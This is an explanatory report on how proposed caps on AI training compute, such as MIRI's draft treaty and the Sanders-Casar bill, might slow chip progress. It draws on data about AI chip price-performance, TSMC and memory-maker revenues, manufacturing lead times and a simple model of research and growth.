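# Fast or slow hardware progress under limits on AI training

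## What training limits and hardware progress are

A training limit is a rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. As of December 2026, no government enforces one. Researchers and legislators have drafted several, mostly because they fear that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them. Hardware progress is the yearly improvement in chips' speed per dollar and electricity use per operation. It does not include making more chips.

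A treaty could forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A training run builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, on a large body of data, and it occupies many chips for weeks or months. FLOP are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a run performs, and 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, might have a faster generation half finished when the treaty takes effect. Its biggest customers would have wanted those chips partly for larger training runs, which they could no longer start. They would still have uses for the chips, since answering users' questions also requires them and the treaty might lapse some day. Nvidia would have to decide whether to finish the new generation, and the governments that signed the treaty would have to decide whether they want it to.

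### Training compute

Training compute, the total number of operations in a run, is a product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that became the usual unit for comparing computing power, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data, so their utilisation, the share of top speed they reach in practice, might be 40%. At that rate, a thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second and complete 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

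Money enters through the first two factors:

number of chips × speed per chip = dollars spent on chips × price-performance

Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of chips buys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the cost of sixteen H100s in 2025 as about $500,000. At that price, a dollar bought about 32 billion operations per second, and the thousand chips in the example cost $31 million. Suppose a new generation of chips doubles price-performance. Without a limit, a company with $31 million of the new chips can put 2 × 10^24 FLOP into a month's run. Under the treaty, the company can't exceed 10^24 FLOP, but it can reach that limit in a month with $16 million of chips, or in two weeks with the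 full $31 million.

Developers have increased their spending very quickly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures come from *Our latest work* (2026), a listing by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. They include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the growth in spending on training alone.

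Arguments about slowing AI often fail to distinguish between faster chips, more chips, and permission to use many chips on one large training run. Faster chips raise the speed per chip or per dollar. More chips add to total computing power even if each is no better than last year's, so if a government froze chip design but factories kept running, the total would still grow. Permission is a separate legal matter. A company could own a hundred thousand of the fastest chips in the world and still be barred from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a single model. MIRI's draft covers the three in separate articles on training, the chip supply chain, and research, including research into better chips.

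The number of chips can mean the installed stock, which is every AI chip in use, or the flow of new chips each year. People usually count both in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Tenfold in two years is a little over threefold a year, and at that pace about two-thirds of the stock is less than a year old. A change in the flow would therefore affect the stock quite soon, but the whole existing stock would already be in place when a training limit began.

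### Training and inference

Inference is running a model that has already been trained. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. Proposals target training mainly because of this gap. Clusters of 10,000 chips are hard to hide, and a rule that covers only training can let the public keep the AI services it already uses. MIRI's draft would let inference on today's models continue. Serving hundreds of millions of people takes many copies of a model, and therefore many chips, so a limit on training would not affect a large part of the demand for hardware.

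The line between training and inference has blurred. "Reasoning" models do better when they run for longer on a question, so some capability now comes from inference. Developers also train finished base models further, and this post-training can add a good deal of skill for comparatively little compute. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft therefore gives post-training a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

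### Algorithmic progress

As methods and data improve, the same number of training FLOP yields a more capable model, which is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses it as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, a run of 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

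How fast this happens is poorly known, and the estimates Barnett cites range from 3x to 60x a year. The 3x estimate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the long first stage of a run. The 60x estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The average of the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, was 60x, and the median was 16x. He expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

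Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, gives a lower best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The published estimates he collected for pre-training have error bars running from 1.1x to 300x. The estimates differ largely because the studies hold different things constant. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* kept the data and model size fixed and found only about 1.6x a year, which suggests that better data and larger runs account for a good part of the higher figures. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year, but that figure also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that their estimate of algorithmic progress is around 3x with both effects removed, and lists two other estimates of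 similar size.

These differences greatly affect what a training limit allows. If the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP for two years and progress is 3x a year, a legal run at the end of that time matches one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. At 10x a year it matches a run of 10^26 FLOP, and at 60x a run of 3.6 × 10^27. For comparison, MIRI counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

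There is fair reason to think progress under a limit would be slower than these rates. Scher measured how little compute developers needed to reach a level that others had mostly reached already. Such followers can learn from stronger models, for instance by training on their output, and they would lose this source of progress if the strongest models stopped improving. Ho adds that some innovations may help more in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A cap on the size of runs would cut off gains of this sort. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any limit now under discussion, so how much of the measured progress depends on scale is still a guess.

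### The rules on offer

The mildest rules, which have already been adopted, use training compute only to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets safety-disclosure duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. American states have enacted at least three laws on frontier AI. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers who led those laws called on AI companies to go further and coordinate a slower pace. A June 2026 federal executive order set up a process for developers to show models to the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's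 *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary. None of these rules caps the size of a training run, so a company that meets its duties may train with 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something stricter. In June 2026 his company proposed audits, and a government power to block dangerous models, for developers that train above 10^25 FLOP and also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. His plan of 30 November goes further. It has five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* sets out:

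- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block a model;
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with "employee-like access";
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor;
- safety standards that a company must meet before it advances further.

The plan is still a proposal. It contains no FLOP ceiling, and Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It could stop individual training runs case by case, but it is not a training limit in the sense used here. The only concrete slowdown so far is Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial", since American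 developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, includes a training limit. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause advanced development until a new federal department has rules in place. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that 10^25 operations would trigger the pause and that both versions of the bill are still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also need a veto-proof majority or the signature of a president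 who told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

MIRI's much tighter draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere, starting from an agreement between the United States and China, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), whose weights anyone can download, already exceed that limit, so new models would have to be trained with less compute than some existing ones. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

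Because algorithmic progress weakens a limit over time, the same draft also restricts research. It would let an international body prohibit work on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, while leaving narrow uses such as medical diagnosis alone. Barnett thinks some such restriction is necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. Compliance is harder to check than with a limit on chips, since research can happen on a whiteboard. The proposed methods are interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

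The strictest limits are full halts. In the emergency plan that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis call the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments might switch off all AI chips, which would end inference as well as training. Their "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop production of new AI chips worldwide but could leave existing ones running. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, treats an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development as the extreme form of restraint and objects that it may also stop the safety research that a halt is supposed to allow time for.

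In the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signers include senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some of the tools are a long way off. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness grade, meaning that not even a working prototype existed, to chips that report their own location and to controls inside the chip that restrict what it computes.

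## Where faster AI chips come from and who pays for them

Most of the speed that AI chips gained between 2012 and 2024 came from changes in how they do arithmetic. A much smaller part came from better manufacturing, which is what people usually mean by Moore's law. Phone and PC makers help pay for better manufacturing, but few buyers outside AI have much use for a chip that multiplies matrices of 4-bit numbers.

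### One generation taken apart

Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and its successor, the B200, in 2024. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, puts their top speeds at about 4,000 trillion and 20,000 trillion operations per second. The H100 figure is four times the chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic because it counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which run twice as fast, and assumes that half of the multiplications involve a zero and can be skipped.

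Dally's slides break down Nvidia's gains since 2012. So does an older set, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), which stops at the H100. The difference between the two breakdowns accounts for the B200's fivefold gain:

- About 2x came from putting two dies in one package. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the H100 has only one.
- Another 2x came from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.
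- Roughly 1.2x came from a refined version of the H100's manufacturing process.

Each of the B200's dies is already about as large as a lithography machine can print, so Nvidia could add silicon only by joining two of them with a very fast connection. Epoch AI compares chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each operation, so speed gained by switching to 4-bit operations doesn't count as an improvement. On that measure, the B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Buyers paid for the extra silicon, with the B200 costing about 1.4 times as much as the H100. In late 2025, a dollar spent on the B200 therefore bought 1.76 times as much computing.

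This breakdown leaves out high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and interconnect, the links between chips, because top speed counts only arithmetic. Both determine how much of that speed a buyer can use. The B200 reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second, about 2.4 times the H100's rate, and exchanges data with other chips at 1.8 terabytes per second, twice the H100's rate. Memory and interconnect speeds matter most for inference, especially by AI agents that work through many steps. In a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Jason Li used an index that counts memory and links as well as arithmetic. He found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Arithmetic speed alone therefore understates how much recent chips have helped companies that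 serve AI models.

### Twelve years of gains

The top speed of a single Nvidia chip rose about 5,000-fold from the K20X of 2012 to the B200. Dally attributes the rise to five sources. Their effects multiply, so the last column gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats (32 bits down to 4) | 32x | 41% |
| Instructions specialised for matrix arithmetic | 12.5x | 30% |
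| Process node (28 nanometres down to 4) | 3x | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2x | 8% |
| Two dies instead of one | 2x | 8% |

Shorter numbers help so much because the energy used to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their length. Dally (2026), in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, compared it to long multiplication, in which every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Going from 32 bits to 16 cut the energy to a quarter.

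Specialised instructions reduce the energy spent on overhead for each arithmetic operation. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and then fetch the numbers. On an older process that Dally uses as his standard, this took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 1.5 picojoules for a single multiply-and-add. In 2017 Nvidia introduced a single instruction that multiplies two small matrices. It performs 128 arithmetic operations, which use 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

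The 3x for the process node is the most debatable entry. Dally credits manufacturing only with the improvement in speed per watt, but density improved by more than that. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has about 80 billion, on a die less than one and a half times as large. The matrix circuits needed that room, so an accounting by area would give manufacturing a larger share. Nvidia also designs chips and pays others to make them, so it has some interest in crediting design with most of the improvement. Even if the process factor were 8x, it would account for only about a quarter of the total.

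### The measured trend

These figures overstate the growth in computing speed per dollar, because chip prices rose too. Epoch AI adds up the computing speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It finds that this price-performance grew about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

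The twelve quarters include little more than one change of chip generation, so growth was uneven. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the B200's family of chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a lower long-run rate of 32% a year since the early 2010s, or a doubling about every 2.5 years.

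Price-performance also depends on sellers' profit margins. In late 2025 a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much computing as a dollar spent on the GB300, a newer Blackwell chip. Much of that gap may be Nvidia's margin, because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300. If Nvidia cut its prices, measured price-performance would rise without any technical progress.

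Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's 2020 A100, which works out to 32% a year.

Hardware progress accounts for a little under half of the growth in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of 1.49, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

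### How much is left

Some past sources of efficiency gains are nearly exhausted. Instruction overhead is down to about 11% in the chips Nvidia now ships, so removing all of it would add only about a tenth to their efficiency. Number formats went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Dally expects formats well below four bits, though he says the easy steps are over. Nvidia's current 4-bit format already makes every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the true size to 4.5 bits per number and the accuracy close to that of a 6-bit format. In his 2024 slides, Dally projected another tenfold gain in efficiency from number formats, skipping zeros and moving data less.

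Manufacturing still improves, but slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, plans volume production on its A14 process in 2028. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that, at the same speed, A14 chips would use 25% to 30% less power than chips made on the company's 2-nanometre process, N2, and would pack in close to 20% more circuitry. N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025, about three years before A14 is due, so efficiency would improve by 10% to 13% a year. Dally's figure of 3x over twelve years works out to just under 10% a year.

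Denser chips are no longer necessarily cheaper. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk reported that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity, and that A14 capacity will cost more still.

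The Asterisk article also predicted that physics would stop transistors from shrinking by about 2030. Heat makes very small switches flip at random, and light can't draw features much finer than its wavelength. TSMC has since scheduled two variants of its A14 process for 2029, one of which saves just over 6% of chip area. A sudden stop around 2030 therefore looks unlikely, but gains that small are what one would expect near a limit.

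Memory speed also limits AI chips. Over twenty years, the data rate of ordinary memory rose 30-fold, while the arithmetic speed of processors rose 90,000-fold. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap by stacking memory chips in layers. But the stacks trap heat, and hot memory has to refresh its contents more often, which produces more heat.

### Who pays

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. About $155 billion of the 2025 total went to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that components for the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52 billion in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before. Most of the difference between what buyers spend and what components cost is gross profit for the chip designers, who pay for their research out of it.

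The four designers buy nearly all of the world's supply of some components and only a small part of others:

| Component | Share of an AI chip's component cost, late 2025 | Share of world supply that the four designers bought in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 63% | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | 15% | 80% to over 90% |
| Advanced logic (the processor dies) | 13% | 11% to 12% |

The cost shares come from Epoch AI's estimates by component, and the supply shares come from its explorer and its separate study of supply constraints. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of the advanced logic.

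AI has changed the business of the memory makers. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make nearly all HBM. Micron estimated the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Samsung forecast an operating profit above 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, almost nine times the figure a year earlier (The Standard, *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast*, 2026). Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the lithography machines for them.

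AI accelerators brought in only a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or a little over $20 billion. The broader category of high-performance computing, which also includes processors for PCs and servers, brought in 58%, and smartphones 29%. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing had reached 68% of revenue and smartphones had fallen to 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Smartphone revenue still rose in dollars, from an average of about $9 billion a quarter in 2025 to close to $10 billion in that quarter, but computing customers supplied most of the growth. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that TSMC now expects revenue to rise about 44% in 2026, to roughly $176 billion.

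Most of what TSMC reinvests goes into factories. From 2021 to 2025 it spent $167 billion on capital projects and $30 billion on research. Its capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025, and its budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. Companies that sell designs or machines spend a larger share on research. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, spent €4.3 billion on research in 2024, with sales of €28.3 billion. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research in the year to January 2025, with revenue of $130.5 billion.

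Phone and PC buyers would probably keep paying for new process nodes if AI companies bought fewer chips. Smartphone makers alone paid TSMC about $35 billion in 2025, several times its research budget. Phone and PC sales could not support TSMC's current rate of factory building, so new nodes might spread more slowly, and TSMC might also introduce them less often. Still, a broad set of customers pays for the manufacturing improvements that raise efficiency by about 10% a year. Packaging and HBM depend much more on AI buyers, and without them the makers would have little reason to improve either much further.

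Chip design also depends on AI buyers, but it costs much less. In his 2026 talk, Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that is $1.5 billion, about 1% of what buyers paid for Nvidia's AI chips in 2025. Nvidia's total research bill is several times larger because it also covers software, networking and other products. But the company could lose a large part of its sales and still afford the work on number formats and matrix circuits that produced most of the past gain. The money for new factories and memory lines is more exposed to a fall in orders. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, as saying chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if there were a slowdown in new AI models.

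### Lead times

A cut in research spending affects the chips on sale only after a delay, which differs greatly between stages of chip development. The delay is longest for lithography. ASML began work on EUV lithography in the late 1990s, and chipmakers first used it for volume production around 2019. Design is much faster, taking a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. TSMC's customers now start working with the company at least two to three years before they need capacity.

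| Stage | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New generation of lithography | a decade or more | history of EUV |
| New process node, from development to high-volume production | 5 to 7 years | TSMC on A14 |
| New leading-edge factory | 4 to 5 years | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of an existing factory | about 2 years, including 12 to 18 months' wait for ASML machines | Epoch AI |
| Design of a new AI chip | 1 to 3 years | IAPS, TSMC |
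| Manufacture of a finished design | about 4 months | Epoch AI |

Customers are already submitting designs for A14, so a cut in research in 2027 would hardly change the process nodes of 2028 and 2029. It could change the number formats, circuits and memory of chips due in 2029, because designers settle those much later. The cut would therefore first affect the parts of hardware progress that depend most on AI buyers.

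### A model of research and progress

Economists often describe the link between research and progress with one equation:

growth of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, in this case price-performance, and its growth is the proportional change per year. S is research effort, usually measured as research spending divided by researchers' wages, and a is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how growth responds to extra effort. Doubling the effort doubles growth if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is above zero, a fixed research effort produces slower and slower growth.

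The long-run rate follows in two steps. For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^β at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives:

long-run growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

In the long run, the rate of progress depends on how fast research effort grows. The level of effort affects how advanced the technology is at any given date, but not the long-run rate.

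*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurement for chips. It estimates the research effort of chipmakers and their suppliers since 1971 and compares it with transistor density, which grew about 35% a year, doubling about every two years. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew about five times as fast as research effort, which grew about 7% a year, so λ/β is about 5. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

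With these values, and with price-performance growing at 49% a year today, the model predicts that progress would slow gradually if research effort stopped growing but stayed at its present level. Price-performance would still be growing at about 33% a year after five years, and that rate would take more than twelve years to fall to 22%. If research effort halved instead, the rate would drop to 22% as soon as lead times allowed, and the effect would matter within a generation or two of chips.

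The size of both effects depends on λ, but Bloom and colleagues' data determine only the ratio λ/β. If λ were 0.5 and β 0.1, halving research would slow progress to about 33% a year instead of 22%, and after five years of a freeze, progress would be about 40% a year.

The model also represents progress as smooth, with each step a little harder than the last. That fits four decades of transistor density better than it fits AI chips, whose largest gain came from shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4. Designers can't repeat that gain, however much they spend. If they find nothing to replace it, price-performance will grow more slowly than the equation predicts, even if research budgets keep rising.

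## How a limit on training would reach the chip industry

A training limit would leave chip research legal, so it could slow hardware progress only indirectly. AI companies might order fewer chips, which would leave chipmakers less money for research. Chipmakers and their lenders might expect lower sales and cut back before orders fell. Chip designers also use AI models, which would improve more slowly under a limit.

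### Fewer orders

How far chip orders fall depends first on how much AI computing goes into the training runs that a limit forbids. Developers divide their computing between inference and research and development (R&D). The final training run for a released model uses only part of the R&D computing. The rest goes to smaller experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released.

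Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, with 9.6% of that going to the final training runs of the models it released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of the bill at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

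The error bars are wide because Denain and Wu had to convert each model's FLOP into dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices. Their shares also measure spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of actual operations is somewhat higher. But at OpenAI the final runs' share may have fallen since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company's R&D computing bill rose to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

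The split between R&D and inference varies by company and year:

| Developer and period | R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 70% | about 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

The 2024 row uses press reports that Epoch AI collected, and the next row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also provides the spending data behind Anthropic's 2025 figure. The last row comes from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, which Tom's Hardware analysed in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The R&D share in that row includes staff use of Claude, which a training limit would not forbid.

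Most of the world's AI chips are used outside the frontier labs. The explorer's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at roughly 16 million, so the five labs had about 38% of it. The rest runs recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models and the products of smaller developers.

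Multiplying these shares gives the part of AI computing that a limit would reach. If R&D takes half to two-thirds of the five labs' computing, and final runs take 10% to 23% of that R&D computing, then final runs use about 2% to 6% of the world's AI computing. All of the labs' R&D uses 19% to 25%. Both ranges leave out smaller developers, some of whose runs would also exceed a strict limit.

A rule that caps the size of each training run but not the number of runs would still allow most experiments. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which costs $1 million to $2 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. OpenAI's 2025 R&D budget would pay for more than 4,000 runs of that size. Developers would lose the large experiments that show whether a method still works at scale, but they could keep using their chips for small ones. MIRI's draft treaty would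 affect more of this computing because it also restricts the research.

Contracts would delay the fall in orders. Anthropic buys computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Anthropic can leave most of its large contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms. The largest exception is a deal for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity from SpaceXAI. Either side can end that deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in early 2027. A government ban might give buyers legal grounds to get out of other contracts, but that would probably take time to settle.

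However, Anthropic owes much of this money to cloud companies, which decide how many more chips to order. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson predicts that if AI progress slowed, cloud companies would stop building and earn returns on the data centres they already had. Amazon did something similar with warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged. New chip orders could therefore fall within months, while deliveries under existing contracts continued for a year or more.

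### The size of the loss

A simple formula gives the share of revenue that chipmakers would lose:

revenue loss = a × s × (1 − r)

A limit on training would cut revenue from leading-edge chips by a × s × (1 − r), where a is AI's share of that revenue, s is the share of AI demand that the rule forbids, and r is the share of the forbidden demand that moves to permitted uses. With a = 0.6, s = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the loss is 9%. If governments halted sales of all new AI chips, s would be 1 and r would be 0, so the loss would be 60%.

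AI accelerators brought TSMC a little over $20 billion in revenue in 2025. According to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), the company expects that revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. At that rate it would reach about $34 billion in 2026, or a fifth of total revenue. TSMC earns 79% of its wafer revenue from 7-nanometre and newer processes, so accelerators would account for roughly a quarter of its advanced business.

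That is probably too low. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the broader category, was about $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of $18 billion a quarter in 2025. Accelerator sales growth at the forecast rate would account for only about $3 billion of the increase. Much of the rest presumably came from ordinary processors and networking chips for AI data centres. Counting the whole category as AI would raise a to about 0.86, which is too high because the category includes PCs. The calculations below use 0.5.

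The middle of the range for s is 0.04 for final runs, and the upper end is 0.25 for all R&D at the five labs. The least certain number is r. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. If it moved half of the $5.9 billion to serving customers, its serving capacity would grow about 2.2-fold. Its spending on serving had grown 2.3-fold over the previous year, and the company says customers still wanted more than it could supply. So r could plausibly reach 0.5 within about a year, at least for Anthropic.

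The last column of the table applies the research model described earlier to these losses, assuming λ = 1 and that research effort falls in proportion to revenue. Without a limit on training, price-performance grows 49% a year.

| Rule | s | r | Revenue loss | Growth of price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large final training runs | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1% | 48% a year |
| Ban on all R&D computing at the five labs | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6% | 45% a year |
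| The same ban, with no chips moved to other uses | 0.25 | 0 | 12.5% | 42% a year |
| Halt to all new AI chips | 1 | 0 | 50% | 22% a year |

A 6% loss would set TSMC back by about two months of growth at its 2026 rate, and a 50% loss by almost two years. Assuming a proportional cut in research is pessimistic for the milder rules, since Nvidia could easily afford to maintain its spending on chip design.

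TSMC has more customers outside AI than most of the AI chip supply chain. AI chips account for more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory sales, so a halt to AI chip production would eliminate nearly all of those sales.

### Would other buyers take the chips?

Supporters and critics of a pause have argued since at least 2023 over whether demand for chips would hold up. Supporters expect a limit to weaken every input to AI progress at once, including chip research, factory building and the number of people who enter the field, so that chip designs after a pause would be well behind where they would otherwise have been. Some also cite the chip shortage of 2023, arguing that manufacturers that expanded cautiously during a boom would be even more cautious if their largest customers cut back.

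Critics reply that Nvidia built its business on video games, that use of existing models would keep growing, and that robots could use many chips even if AI improved no further. They also think factories and expertise limit hardware progress more than demand does. If so, removing some demand would do little to slow that progress.

Games are a weak part of the critics' case. Nvidia's gaming business had revenue of about $11 billion in the year to January 2025, less than a tenth of the company's total. That would pay for several new chip designs, but it could not keep today's factories busy. No one has a good figure for how many AI chips robots use. The argument about inference is much stronger. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. The rental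 price of GPUs rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

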